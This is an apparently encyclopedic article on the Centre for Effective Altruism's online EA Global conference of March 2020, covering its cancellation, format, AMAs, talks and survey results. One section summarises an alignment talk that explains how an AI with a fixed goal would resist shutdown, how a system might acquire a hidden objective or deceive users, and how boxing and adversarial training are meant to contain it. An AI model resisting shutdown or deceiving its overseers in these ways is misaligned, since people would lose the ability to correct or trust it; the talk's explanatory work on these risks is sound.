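# EA Global: Virtual 2020

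## How the San Francisco conference was moved online

EA Global: Virtual 2020 was an online conference that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran on Saturday 21 and Sunday 22 March 2020. It replaced EA Global: San Francisco, an in-person conference that CEA cancelled early that month because of COVID-19, and was the first EA Global held online. It consisted of a public video broadcast, recorded interviews for which anyone could submit questions, and private video meetings for people already registered for the San Francisco conference.

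Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs conferences for the movement, supports local groups, and hosts a discussion site called the EA Forum. CEA's *EA Global* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of conference by who organises them. CEA's staff organise EA Global conferences, choosing the content and deciding who may attend. They mostly admit people who know EA's core ideas well and already act on them in their work, studies or giving. Local or volunteer organisers run EAGx conferences, with money and support from CEA, for a broader and usually more regional audience. The "x" follows the model of TED and TEDx.

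AI comes up at these conferences because part of the movement works on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential, and many of those people count advanced AI among these risks. Two fields have grown out of this concern. AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend, and AI governance is work on the institutions, policies and norms that shape how people build and use AI. Neither was the conference's main focus. In *CEA's plans for 2020*, Max Dalton (2020), CEA's executive director, wrote that the organisation wanted to promote the principles of EA, with global health or existential risk as illustrations, and did not think itself best placed to run things like AI-safety discussion groups.

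### The decision to cancel

On the weekend of 29 February and 1 March, the EA Global team emailed everyone who was due to attend to say it had appointed a board of advisers to help it decide whether to cancel or reschedule the conference. The advisers would look at recent data on the spread of the virus in the San Francisco Bay Area and in the places many attendees would be travelling from. The team added that it might still hold the conference on the planned dates.

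A Forum user quoted this email on 1 March in *Will EA Global San Francisco be cancelled or rescheduled due to COVID-19?*, a post that linked to a question of the same name on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The median forecast that day gave about a 60% chance that the conference would be cancelled or rescheduled. The community's prediction later reached 85%, with 108 forecasters taking part, and the question resolved Yes.

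CEA cancelled EA Global within days of the weekend email, by 5 March at the latest and probably by 4 March. On Wednesday 4 March, Linch, a local organiser, drafted a notice that all medium and large EA meetups in the Bay Area would stop, and gave the cancellation of EA Global as one of the reasons. The notice, *All Bay Area EA events will be postponed until further notice*, appeared on the Forum on the evening of 5 March, California time. It links to a news page of 5 March, so Linch must have edited the draft after Wednesday and may have added the mention of the cancellation then.

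This was early compared with the local authorities' advice. The Bay Area then had about 30 confirmed cases among some seven million people. Using a rough model, Linch estimated that a medium-sized event should be cancelled once the area had several thousand actual infections. The area might have passed that level a week earlier, or infections might still have had to double four times to reach it. Shortly after Linch wrote the notice, two Bay Area counties, San Mateo and Santa Clara, advised people to cancel non-essential public events, while San Francisco's health department was still advising organisers not to cancel.

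*Joan Gass: Opening talk* (Gass, 2020) describes how the advisory board worked. Gass, CEA's managing director, did not sit on the board but watched its discussions. Amy Labenz, who led the EA Global team, had spent months preparing the conference and knew that this made it hard to be objective about cancelling it. Labenz therefore asked each adviser, after they made a recommendation, what would change their mind. She also collected arguments in an anonymous shared document so that nobody could judge an argument by its author's rank. The account is friendly, since Gass was speaking about a colleague and told the story as an example of the community's values at their best. But it describes the procedure in specific terms, and the attendees' email confirms that the board existed before the decision.

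*EA Organization Updates February 2020*, a monthly round-up published on 15 March, still listed the conference as "postponed or cancelled". CEA's event page announced three replacements. A virtual conference would take place on 21 and 22 March. EA Global: London, from 30 October to 1 November, would take more people than planned, to bring the worldwide community together in one place. The next in-person EA Global in San Francisco would be held in 2021. Metaculus' question *Will EA Global London 2020 be cancelled or rescheduled due to COVID-19?* (2020) resolved Yes on 8 July.

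### Who could use what

CEA posted the details on the Forum on the evening of Monday 16 March, less than five days before the broadcast began. It asked readers for patience because it was organising a new type of conference at two weeks' notice.

Anyone could watch the broadcast on YouTube or on a Forum page without registering, and CEA encouraged viewers to invite friends. It ran from 10:30 am to 2:30 pm Pacific time on both days. CEA chose these hours to suit the United States and Europe, where most of its attendees lived. The broadcast ran from 5:30 to 9:30 pm in London and from 6:30 to 10:30 pm in Berlin, but in Beijing it ran from 1:30 to 5:30 am on Sunday and Monday. Viewers in East Asia who didn't want to stay up could wait for the recordings, which CEA planned to put on YouTube straight after the conference.

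The one-on-one meetings were for a much smaller group. CEA regarded connections between attendees as among the most valuable parts of an EA Global, and it tried to keep them through Grip, a networking app that people admitted to the San Francisco conference already had. Attendees filled in a profile, looked for people to talk to, and booked times to meet by video in a "virtual meeting room" inside the app. When a Forum user asked whether only people registered for San Francisco could join, Labenz said yes, because the format was new and her team wanted to test it and fix its faults before opening it to more people. CEA had warned that it was very uncertain how well the rooms would work.

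People without a registration could use a Forum thread to leave their contact details and say whom they wanted to meet. The thread served the same purpose as the registered attendees' system, but had no search, calendar or video link. Some people were also confused about the difference between the two groups. One unregistered user could not save sessions on the agenda site, which ran on Grip, and feared that they would be unable to watch the livestream either. The livestream was open to them, but the link was not due to appear on the agenda until Saturday morning in California, when it would be late on Saturday for this user.

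Viewers could talk in a live chat beside the YouTube video, and Dalton later mentioned a lot of discussion on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The Slack discussion was probably for registered attendees. When a viewer asked on the Forum whether there was an official place to chat in real time, people suggested the YouTube chat and a Discord server (a group chat space) that volunteers ran independently of CEA, but nobody mentioned Slack.

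### How CEA made the programme

CEA had promised a live host and "pre-recorded videos", and a reader asked whether that meant old talks. Labenz replied that most of the talks were new and that her team was recording them that day, along with the interviews for the question sessions. Two were recordings of "greatest hits" from past EA Global conferences, which CEA was showing as a test. Only the parts between the videos would be live. Labenz would give a welcome talk and a host named Nathan would introduce the videos, both from the home they shared in Detroit.

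She gave two reasons for this. CEA would learn more about what people liked by trying several types of content at once, which would help if it held more online events, and videos that already existed as separate files could go on YouTube sooner. Having the videos ready also meant that very little could go wrong on the day, which must have mattered to a team with two weeks to prepare and no experience of the format. However, viewers couldn't question speakers straight after their talks, because the speakers had finished days earlier.

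CEA partly addressed this with AMAs ("Ask Me Anything" sessions), in which speakers answered questions that the public had posted. Earlier guests on the Forum had typed their replies, but these speakers answered on camera. CEA played the videos during the broadcast and linked to them from the original threads.

The busiest thread was for questions to Toby Ord, a moral philosopher who co-founded the EA movement and whose book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, had come out about two weeks earlier. Aaron Gertler, a Forum moderator, opened it from Ord's account on the evening of 16 March and asked for questions by 10 am Pacific time on Wednesday 18 March, when Ord planned to record. The thread has since reached 82 comments, including replies. The question with the most votes was how likely humanity would be to recover from a catastrophe that killed 50%, 90% or 99% of the population. One with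 nearly as many votes was whether it worried Ord that so few peer-reviewed papers make the case for taking AI risk seriously in terms of present-day machine learning. Other people asked about the biggest mistake the EA community was making, Ord's top three productivity tips, and something funny that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had once said.

One reader objected to the timing of Ord's AMA. *The Precipice* was on sale in Britain but only available for pre-order elsewhere, so many people could not have read it yet. The reader expected to have plenty of questions after reading the book and did not want to waste Ord's time on ones it already answered. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, had published a book in October and held an AMA in December, and the reader thought that gap was much more comfortable. The reader asked whether Ord could postpone the AMA or do a second one. The reply was that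 Ord would also do a written AMA later in the year, but this one had to happen now so that there would be video answers for the conference.

The complaint was fair, and the reply more or less conceded it. The broadcast set the date of the AMA, and readers had to work around it. Recording the answers also prevented the back-and-forth that a written thread allows. One person who had asked whether economic growth helps or harms the long-term future later thought of another consideration, but could only add it with a note that Ord had already recorded his answers. *Toby Ord* (Grimes, 2020), a transcript of the session, dates it to 21 March, the first day of the broadcast.

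In *AMA*, Gertler opened a similar thread for Elie Hassenfeld, the chief executive of GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities. Hassenfeld was recording on the same Wednesday, so the deadline for questions was 6 pm. Somebody later posted a link to the video, and readers wrote shared notes. One of them pasted a summary under a question about whether GiveWell should value gender equality for its own sake. According to the notes, Hassenfeld said that GiveWell looked mainly at a charity's direct effects and had not made equality a focus, but could in principle value it for itself.

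A third AMA was with Leah Edgerton, the executive director of Animal Charity Evaluators, which evaluates animal charities in roughly the way GiveWell evaluates charities that help people. EARadio, a podcast of effective altruism talks, carries the Hassenfeld and Edgerton sessions under the label "Virtual EAG 2020", along with a conversation on AI governance between Markus Anderljung and Ben Garfinkel. It also has the closing remarks by Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of CEA (*Will MacAskill closing remarks*, 2020).

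### The opening talk and the weekend itself

Gass gave the opening talk. She began with the virus, which people in EA had been discussing online and modelling with whatever data they could find before it was mainstream news, then mostly told her own story. At 19 she read *The Life You Can Save*, a book on the duty to give to the world's poor, and could no longer buy a coffee without thinking about what else the money could have done. A friend in Uganda, David, had decided to give away 10% of his income and found that this freed him from agonising over every small purchase. Later, a housemate in Boston, Scott, switched from global health to animal welfare halfway through a public health degree because he thought his work would do more good there. David and Scott both changed the course of her career, and she asked the audience to do the same for one another over the weekend.

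In the talk, Gass also warned about pressure to conform. Over lunch at an EA organisation, a friend of hers had argued carefully that advanced AI was much further off than most people there believed, and someone at the table jokingly called the friend a heretic. Gass found this very worrying, even as a joke. She asked people with status or popular opinions to say how confident they were and what would change their minds, and asked everyone to praise good reasoning even when they disagreed with its conclusions. A few weeks earlier, Labenz had also asked the advisory board what would change their minds.

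During the broadcast, a viewer asked whether there could be breaks between talks in future. CEA answered that it had fit as much as possible into four hours because of the time zones, and that anyone watching on YouTube could pause the stream and catch up at 1.5 times the speed. A viewer who pauses for fifteen minutes needs half an hour at that speed to catch up, and is out of step with the live chat until then.

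CEA had no venue to vacate on Sunday night, so it kept the Grip meeting rooms open for another week, until Sunday 29 March, and told attendees to keep booking meetings.

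## What the speakers said about AI

Two recorded talks were about AI, and Toby Ord was often asked about it. CEA held a second online conference in June 2020 and published talks from both events that summer, so they are easy to mix up. Ord took questions at both, but according to the labels and dates from EARadio and Grimes, the governance conversation and his "Fireside chat and Q&A" took place in March.

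CEA's transcript of Rohin Shah's survey of AI alignment doesn't name an event. CEA's Forum account, EA Global, posted the transcript on 29 July, between the governance conversation (24 July) and Gass's opening talk (31 July). The account posted no talk that EARadio assigns to June until 20 August. Shah therefore probably spoke in March, though the order of posting doesn't prove it.

### How an AI system could end up with the wrong goal

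Shah was a sixth-year PhD student at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and wrote a weekly newsletter on alignment research. He began *What's been happening in AI alignment?* by explaining why most people in the field work on alignment. AI systems smarter than people could become the dominant force on the planet, and people might then fare as gorillas have since humans took over their habitats. Shah argued that people should have a sound technical reason to expect powerful AI to be beneficial, and that they did not yet have one, but he did not conclude that a catastrophe was likely.

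Another argument is that strong optimisation tends to produce extremes. American men average about five feet ten, but most professional basketball players are well over six feet because teams select for height. A powerful AI system would select very strongly among possible actions, so everyday reasoning may be a poor guide to what it will probably do. This worry led researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to study how intelligence works at a basic level. One of their topics was "embedded agency", the problem that standard models treat an agent as separate from its environment, although any real agent is part of it.

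Shah then discussed what he called the specification problem, also known as outer alignment. Designers build AI systems as if they had a perfect description of the right behaviour in every possible situation, and focus on getting the system to meet it, but nobody has such a description. In a well-known thought experiment, a system whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. It is surprisingly hard to write a goal that rules this out.

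The main proposal was value learning, in which the system uses people's behaviour or feedback to learn what they want. The "values" need not be moral. A robot that learned how somebody likes a room cleaned, and reliably cleaned it that way, would count.

Researchers have a formal version of this called an assistance game, in which one human knows the true goal but cannot state it, and one agent has to infer the goal and pursue it. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. But an agent that is unsure of the goal can treat the human's attempt to switch it off as evidence that it has been doing a poor job, so it has a reason to allow the shutdown.

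As an invented example, suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +4 or −6 to the human, and switching the agent off is worth 0. An agent that goes ahead regardless gets −1 on average, and one that switches itself off gets 0. If it leaves the choice to the human, who knows what the action is worth, the human allows it at +4 and stops it at −6, for an average of +2. The agent therefore serves its own goal best by letting the human control the off switch.

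The example assumes that the human chooses correctly, which Shah saw as a serious difficulty. An assistance game requires a good model of how people's preferences relate to their behaviour, and social scientists have long struggled to build one. A theorem rules out a solution in the fully general case, but Shah pointed out that only the real-world case matters, and called it "merely very, very difficult". Assistance games also take an enormous amount of computation to solve.

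Other researchers wanted people to demonstrate good behaviour or rate behaviour the agent proposed. Still others hoped to build an agent whose basic motivation was to help, an idea known as corrigibility. Like a good personal assistant, such an agent would learn its user's travel preferences so that it could book a flight without asking about every detail.

A system that learns from human feedback may never do better than the people who give the feedback. Shah contrasted this with AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move no human would have played. AlphaGo could find the move because the rules of Go define winning perfectly, so it did not need a person's approval. For tasks without such a rule, researchers hoped to train a system to approximate in minutes what a person would conclude after, say, a thousand years of thought. Shah named three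 techniques for this (iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling) but had no time to explain them.

Even a supervisor who is smarter than the system can fail to judge its work. Shah imagined an agent with access to a library and the task of writing a new novel. It copies passages from five of the books and joins them into something that reads very well. To catch it, the supervisor would have to search thousands of books for the copied passages, which takes far more work than the copying did. To avoid this problem, the supervisor would need to know everything the agent knows, including how it chose its output. Shah called this requirement "almost obvious", but how to meet it is not obvious. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained systems, would help with this and most of the other problems in the talk.

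A system could also acquire the wrong goal even when its designers had specified the right one. Shah gave the example of a search for a program that plays tic-tac-toe well. The search first finds programs with useful rules of thumb, such as starting in the centre or completing a row when two of its squares are already filled. Eventually it finds one that looks ahead through the possible moves and picks the best. Researchers use the term mesa-optimisation when an optimisation process, such as this search, produces a program that is itself an optimiser.

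Something similar could happen when developers train a neural network. Training adjusts the network's parameters until it performs well on the training examples, and the resulting network might pursue an objective of its own. That objective has to produce good behaviour in training, but it can differ from the intended one in other situations. A system trained on tic-tac-toe might still aim for three in a row when it plays Connect Four, which requires four, and lose badly. The problem of making the network's own objective match the intended one is called inner alignment.

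The main proposal for inner alignment was adversarial training, in which a second AI system, or a team of people and AI, looks for situations where the first would misbehave, for example by deceiving its users. The developers then penalise the first system for that misbehaviour. This corrects only the misbehaviour that the search finds, and a capable system might behave badly in exactly the situations nobody thought of.

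Shah also covered work that tries to limit the damage an AI system can do without changing its goals. Developers could penalise a system for having large effects on the world, in the hope that it could still advise on new laws but could not engineer a pandemic. They could also restrict it to answering questions. One design shuts the user in with the system, with no outside contact, until the system switches itself off.

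Forecasts about AI partly determined which of this research was worth doing, and Shah listed three disputes about them. The first was whether AI capabilities would at some point jump in a way that people could not have predicted from past progress. The second was whether advanced AI would be many services, each doing one task, or a single agent that could do everything. The third was whether current methods with more computing power ("compute") would be enough to produce powerful AI, or whether that would take a deep new insight.

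More compute has since made existing methods much more capable, but the amounts required are very large. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord said that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. Developers have also made large gains by letting models reason for longer before they answer.

### How good the case for AI risk was

Anderljung was a project manager at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford. Garfinkel was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied large-scale risks, and had just begun a doctorate in international relations. In *Fireside Chat*, they returned to a question Garfinkel had raised at EA Global: London in 2018, "How sure are we about this AI stuff?" The transcript is not exact. In it, Garfinkel recalls studying physics and philosophy at Oxford, but the biography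 on the same page lists degrees from Yale.

Garfinkel distinguished two positions on AI. Someone might be confident that it would still be a top priority for effective altruism if all the facts were known, or might think only that it makes sense to put a lot of resources into it now, given how little anyone knows.

Garfinkel thought it was very hard to be sure in the stronger sense. Climate scientists are uncertain about feedback loops and extreme events, but they know roughly how hot the world could get and how bad that would be. With AI, people could not name the quantities that mattered. He compared them to somebody in the 1500s who hears a rough description of the internet as a faster way to communicate and find information. This person might correctly guess that businesses would grow larger, but would be picturing very fast carrier pigeons.

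He felt "pretty good" about the weaker claim, but still thought too much of the movement's effort went to AI. Ideally, he thought, roughly one in five of the people fully committed to improving the long-term future would work on AI. Anderljung suggested that the current figure was three or four in five. Garfinkel thought it might be more than half, but wasn't sure.

These were guesses made in conversation, and they are hard to reconcile. Garfinkel also wanted at least a few dozen people to be thinking about the long-term uses of AI, and said the movement was close to that number. If those few dozen were more than half of the group, one in five of the group would be well short of that. He may have been counting different people each time, or expecting the whole group to grow.

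Garfinkel wanted more people to compare causes. He thought one neglected question was whether people alive now have an unusually good chance to influence the future, or should save their money for later generations to spend. He granted that the number of mathematicians and computer scientists in effective altruism might justify some of the community's focus on AI.

Garfinkel's main complaint was that few people had written down why they worked on AI risk. For some years most of them could point to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which concentrates on a scenario where little happens until very advanced systems appear within days or weeks. Many people later stopped expecting this scenario and found other reasons for concern, but published little about them. Garfinkel thought the shortage of written reasons had been worst around the time of his London talk. Since then Paul Christiano,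 an AI alignment researcher, had argued that AI safety matters even if progress is gradual, and several others, including Shah, had set out their own arguments.

Much of this writing was still in short blog posts, and Garfinkel was uncomfortable about putting a lot of time into a field based on them. Readers often disagreed about what a post meant. One of Christiano's best-known posts, "What Failure Looks Like", did not make clear whether the failure was an active disaster or a lost opportunity. Garfinkel had similar doubts about mesa-optimisation, which he took to be one of MIRI's main reasons for thinking the risk was high. People seemed to understand the term differently, and the paper that introduced it argued that mesa-optimisation might occur, but not that it was a plausible existential risk.

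He thought the gap persisted partly because the work needs someone who knows machine learning and is good at analysing concepts. Newcomers also tended to assume that the experts had already worked everything out in unpublished documents, so they picked narrower topics.

Shah's impression was that virtually everyone in the field accepted the basic argument for working on alignment. This is compatible with what Garfinkel said, because the argument is modest. People can agree that they need a good reason to expect AI to be beneficial and still disagree about how likely a disaster is, how it would happen, or how many people should work on preventing it. Garfinkel was asking for arguments that would settle these questions.

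Agreement within the field is also weak evidence, since people who reject the argument rarely join. A commenter with a strong forecasting record made this point about FHI on the thread Gertler opened for Ord, saying that people who find existential risk urgent try to get jobs there. The commenter would rather have known what undergraduates thought after a course on the subject.

Garfinkel could think of two serious concerns that nobody had written about at length. Allan Dafoe, who led GovAI, was working on structural risks, in which the technology changes society for the worse even though no system malfunctions. Garfinkel compared this to the introduction of agriculture, which had benefits but also brought disease, fixed hierarchies and slavery on a massive scale. If machines replaced human labour and took over the functions of government, democracy might suffer in a similar way. Shah had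 mentioned a related worry, that AI could make wars more destructive or change the world so fast that humanity got stuck with poor values.

The other concern was that if AI systems came to matter morally, people might make serious mistakes in how they treated them. Hardly anyone had asked how plausible this was, or whether it should be a priority for people focused on the long term.

When Anderljung asked Garfinkel for his own justification, Garfinkel said that AI would very likely transform the world, and that there were about half a dozen "vaguely sketched" arguments that people could now influence how this went. By contrast, he said, people can rarely foresee the distant effects of what they do. People who tried to stop Genghis Khan would have been right to do so for the sake of those alive at the time, but the conquests also established trade networks, and nobody could have known whether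 the effect centuries later would be good or bad. AI was one of the few areas where long-range influence seemed at all plausible, so Garfinkel wanted people to learn more about it before they committed to particular projects. This is a good argument for researching the question, but a much weaker one for the share of people then working on AI.

Garfinkel returned to the subject later in 2020, in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. He remembered a time when longtermists felt that AI was by far the most urgent problem, that human-level AI would more likely than not come soon, and that it would arrive suddenly. He felt that something had gone wrong in how the community reached these views, but wasn't sure what. AI has since advanced so quickly that the expectation of short timelines has held up better than he suggested.

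AI governance was still a very small field. Anderljung defined it as everything needed to make AI go well apart from technical safety, and hoped that GovAI would have about a dozen researchers in a few years. GovAI offered ten three-month fellowships a year, and he thought there were probably fewer than a dozen similar junior positions a year elsewhere. Because of the pandemic, he did not know whether that summer's fellows could come to Oxford. The field did not yet have solid answers for companies about what research to publish or how to hold themselves to their own principles.

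Some of Ord's questioners shared Garfinkel's doubts. One of the most popular questions, about the lack of peer-reviewed papers on AI risk, resembled Garfinkel's complaint about blog posts. A reader who worked on AI safety asked how to get more of the movement's many philosophers to work on it, especially on what it means for an AI system to have a mind or be an agent. Others asked which insights about AI had made Ord more or less hopeful about alignment.

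One exchange concerned the plan for humanity in *The Precipice*. Ord proposed that humanity first reduce existential risk to a very low level, then take its time over a "long reflection" on its values before acting on them. A reader doubted that this could be combined with aligned AI. The reader thought that people would have to settle most questions about their values before building such a system, and that it could then speed up any remaining reflection, so the reflection would not be long.

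People posted dozens of questions, too many for one session. The abstract of Ord's transcript describes a discussion of humanity's long future and doesn't mention AI. In his book, Ord had already put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI within a century at about one in ten, higher than for any other single risk. Two weeks before the conference, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) discussed his estimates for particular risks with him in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*.

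One reader had asked Ord what the world would look like in five years if it were making good progress on misaligned AI. In a November 2025 interview on Metacast's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Ord said the case for AI risk was less speculative than it had been in 2020, and worried about how poorly politicians understood the technology.

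## Attendance and the attendee survey

EA Global: Virtual had 456 active users on Grip, a peak of 325 concurrent views on YouTube, and 270 members in the Slack group, according to a mid-year update from the Centre for Effective Altruism (2020). There is no single attendance figure because anyone could watch the broadcast without registering, while only people registered for the San Francisco conference could use Grip.

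Adding these up would count many people two or three times, and the numbers measure different things. *CEA's 2020 Annual Review* (2020) describes the 456 as attendees who activated their profile on the app, some of whom may not have met anyone. The Slack count includes people who joined but never posted. The YouTube figure is the peak number of simultaneous viewers, so the total number of people who watched over the two days was probably much higher.

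The broadcast was open to the whole world, but at its peak it had fewer viewers than Grip had users. The two in-person conferences of 2019 drew about 560 people in London and 500 in San Francisco, according to *CEA's 2019 Annual Review Appendix* (2020).

### Who answered the survey

CEA asked for feedback after the Sunday broadcast ended. It told viewers that a survey was coming and posted the link in a public comment on *EA Global live broadcast*, the Forum page that carried the stream, saying the survey would take about five minutes. Because the link was public, the results may include people who only watched the talks, unless CEA later filtered them out.

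The number of responses has to be estimated from other figures. SEADS (Swiss EA Data Science), a group of data analysts who later studied CEA's event surveys, counted 70 men, 48 women and 4 others in March 2020, so at least 122 people responded. The same table lists 345 people for London in 2019. The total for London was about 378, because CEA reported that 261 people made up 69% of respondents on another question. If people in March were as willing to give their gender, the total was around 135.

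The response to the March 2020 survey was low. CEA wrote in *Summary of Core Feedback Collected by CEA in Spring/Summer 2019* (2019) that it usually received 200 to 400 responses to an EA Global survey. About two thirds of the London attendees responded in 2019, but under a third of Grip users did in March 2020, even if every respondent used Grip.

### CEA's goals

CEA said it had met about half of its goals for the event. It met the goals for making attendees feel welcome and for finding examples of impact, but missed those for new connections and the recommendation score.

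CEA aimed for more than 80% of respondents to agree that EA Global is a place where they feel welcome, and 89% did. CEA described the goal as improving welcomingness, but the target was below its 2019 results of 87% in San Francisco and 92% in London. The wording was also about EA Global in general, so people who had attended several of the conferences might well have answered with earlier ones in mind.

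CEA looked for differences between groups of attendees. In March, attendees of colour gave lower recommendation scores than white attendees, while women and nonbinary attendees gave scores very similar to men's. SEADS found no significant differences by gender, ethnicity or age in how many new people attendees felt able to contact, or in how many useful one-on-one meetings they had. White attendees were significantly more likely to have been to an earlier conference.

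A commenter asked SEADS whether it had shown that the groups were alike or just had too little data to tell them apart. SEADS replied that it had seen no systematic bias of a relevant size, except that there were too few nonbinary respondents to judge. But with only 70 men and 48 women, and recommendation scores as spread out as they were in March, the two averages would have to differ by about 0.8 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, which is more than the drop from London to the virtual conference.

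CEA also aimed to find three case studies of strong impact from the conference. It counted this goal as met but did not describe the cases in the update. The closest example in the annual review is that seven new founders or staff of Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps people start charities, had been referred there from this event or the 2019 EA Global conferences. It is unclear how many of the seven, if any, came from the virtual conference.

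The significance of three strong cases would depend on how strictly CEA judged them. When CEA reviewed its grants to local groups that year, it surveyed 145 group members and judged that only three were strong cases, including a technical researcher whose group had made that career more likely. Three cases of that kind from one weekend would be a good result. But CEA may have been less strict here, and organisers can usually meet a goal of finding successes if they keep looking. Meeting that goal also wouldn't show how the conference affected a typical attendee.

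### The comparison with London

CEA's main measure of a conference is the number of new connections attendees make. CEA asks them roughly how many new people in the EA community they feel able to reach out to because of the event, for example to ask a favour. This is stricter than counting the people they talked to. CEA's target for the virtual conference was an average of five new connections per attendee, and the actual average was 4.4.

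That is slightly below the target and well below the average of 9.6 at EA Global: London 2019. In London, 80% of respondents made five or more new connections, compared with 37% in March. CEA had also hoped to match London's average likelihood-to-recommend score of 8.51 out of 10, but the March event averaged 7.82.

| | Virtual, March 2020 | London 2019 | San Francisco 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees | 456 active on Grip | about 560 | about 500 |
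| Survey responses (estimated) | 122 or more | about 378 | about 287 |
| Likelihood to recommend | 7.82 | 8.51 | 8.21 |
| New connections per attendee | 4.4 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| Five or more new connections | 37% | 80% | – |
| Felt welcome | 89% | 92% | 87% |

London was a demanding baseline because, by CEA's account, it had the highest net promoter score of any EA Global up to then. (This is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 to the recommendation question, minus the percentage who answer 6 or below.) San Francisco is arguably the fairer comparison, since that was the conference CEA had to replace, and the gap with San Francisco is smaller on both measures.

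The drop of 0.69 points from London is too large to be explained by chance in who replied, but the drop of 0.39 from San Francisco could be, given how few people answered in March. Respondents also disagreed more about how good the virtual conference was than about any other event SEADS analysed, with a standard deviation of 2.17 in their scores compared with 1.45 in London.

The difference in connections is much bigger, and the low response rate probably makes it look smaller than it was. After its October 2021 London conference, CEA warned in *The best EA Global yet and other updates* that people who participate actively in an event are more likely both to make connections and to fill in the survey. It expected this to inflate the figures for online events the most, because fewer online attendees reply and their involvement varies more. At the London conference, 74% of in-person attendees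 and 39% of online attendees responded.

The error from people skipping the survey could be large. In the extreme case where nobody who skipped it made any connections, the true average for March would be about 1.2, based on 122 responses from 456 Grip users, while London's would still be about 6.5. The truth is surely nowhere near that extreme.

The 4.4 figure might also be too low, for two reasons. People who only watched the broadcast had no access to Grip, so any who answered the survey would have had few connections to report. CEA also sent out the survey a week before Grip meetings ended, so anyone who replied promptly would have left out people they met afterwards.

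None of this shows how much of the gap was due to meeting online. CEA had months to prepare the London conference and about two weeks for this one. The broadcast lasted four hours a day and consisted mostly of recorded talks, and the weekend fell at the start of a pandemic, when many people had other worries. In-person events can also produce few connections. *CEA's events team* reports that survey respondents averaged 4.6 new connections at a picnic for 191 people that CEA later held in San Francisco.

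The virtual format very likely still explains some of it. CEA thought that most connections at its conferences came from chance conversations or booked one-on-one meetings. The virtual conference had booked meetings, but attendees couldn't meet strangers by chance on Grip as they might in a lunch queue. CEA concluded that the conference had needed more interactive elements.

### Important connections and motivation

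CEA found much less difference between its online and in-person events in whether attendees made at least one important connection. *Wrap Report*, a set of slides, quotes the survey option, which gives a possible job or hire, funding, and a future collaboration as examples. The smaller difference is plausible because somebody who knows whom they need to talk to can book that meeting as easily by video as in person, and one good meeting is enough to count.

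The gap did not close completely, though. In the mid-year update, CEA wrote that a smaller proportion of people made important connections at its June online conference than at previous events. The measure also counts someone who made one important connection the same as someone who made six, so it would miss much of what London offered.

Another problem with both measures is that attendees report connections before anything has come of them. A commenter on CEA's later update suspected that connections made at these events were "a bit fake" and suggested asking attendees some months later whether they had followed them up. CEA said it shared the scepticism and already planned to do this.

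CEA asked attendees of its online events whether the event kept them motivated to do good, and the results were better than for the San Francisco conference in 2019. CEA also received a lot of praise for the online format from people who could not normally travel to a conference. This praise was probably more about the June conference, because nearly everyone with access to Grip in March had been planning to go to San Francisco anyway.

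### What went with a high recommendation score

CEA asked SEADS to find out what makes these conferences valuable to attendees. CEA supplied surveys from 2016 to 2020, but SEADS excluded those from 2016 and 2017 because their structure was too different. The remaining surveys covered nine events from 2018 onwards, including the two online conferences of March and June 2020.

SEADS sorted the survey questions into three groups: community (such as feeling welcome and meeting new people), content (the talks), and logistics (such as the food). It then tried to predict each person's recommendation score from their other answers, using many decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the responses. This method measures a question's importance by scrambling the answers to it and seeing how much worse the predictions get.

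At the in-person events for which SEADS published these results, community questions predicted the recommendation score best, but none of the models predicted it well. They explained 21% of the variation in scores at London in 2018, 13% at London in 2019, and 20% at the three EAGx conferences of 2019.

The earlier surveys also asked how satisfied people were with the event, and the answers did not track the recommendation score as closely as CEA had expected. Satisfaction was easier to predict (the models explained 31% to 53% of it) and depended more on content and logistics. At the EAGx conferences, community questions ranked third, well behind both. An organiser who wants attendees to be satisfied might therefore spend money on different things from one who wants them to recommend the event, and it isn't obvious which is the better sign that a conference did any good.

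SEADS advised organisers to put extra effort into networking and making people feel welcome, especially at in-person events. The March conference was the exception to its main finding, because the content questions predicted the recommendation score better than the community questions did. SEADS suggested that the talks might have been unusually good, or that Slack and the other tools were a poor substitute for meeting face to face. The low number of connections fits the second explanation better. Some respondents may also have watched only the broadcast, and so had little except the talks to judge.

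SEADS acknowledged that its models show correlations and cannot establish why people recommend an event. A commenter thought this caveat should have come much earlier, because some of the causation probably runs the other way. People who are enjoying a conference tend to feel welcome and book more meetings. Someone who arrives already committed to effective altruism, with friends there, may also find it easy to meet people and would recommend the event regardless. In either case, getting attendees to hold more meetings would increase the number of connections but might not raise the recommendation score much.

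## What CEA changed in later online events

By mid-2020 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had run two online conferences. In its update that summer, it concluded that virtual events were worth running. It described them as "normally not quite as good as in-person events" but cheaper to run and easier to attend. CEA tentatively planned to keep holding them alongside in-person events.

CEA later wrote that it had learned a lot from the March conference about how online events differ from live ones, but its only example was the need for more interactive elements. CEA made several other changes between March and June, mostly without explaining why. It had already planned at least one of them in March, when Labenz said that her team would open the networking app to more people once it had tested the meeting rooms.

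### EAGxVirtual in June 2020

CEA first tested its changes at EAGxVirtual, on 13 and 14 June 2020. It organised the event with EA groups in Berlin, Leipzig and Hamburg and with effektiv-spenden.org, a German donation platform. The event focused mainly on one-on-one meetings, but it also had live question sessions, speed meetings and group discussions, so attendees could talk to speakers and strangers in ways that the recorded March programme had not allowed. Sessions covered all time zones, and the organisers encouraged attendees to run their own sessions the following week.

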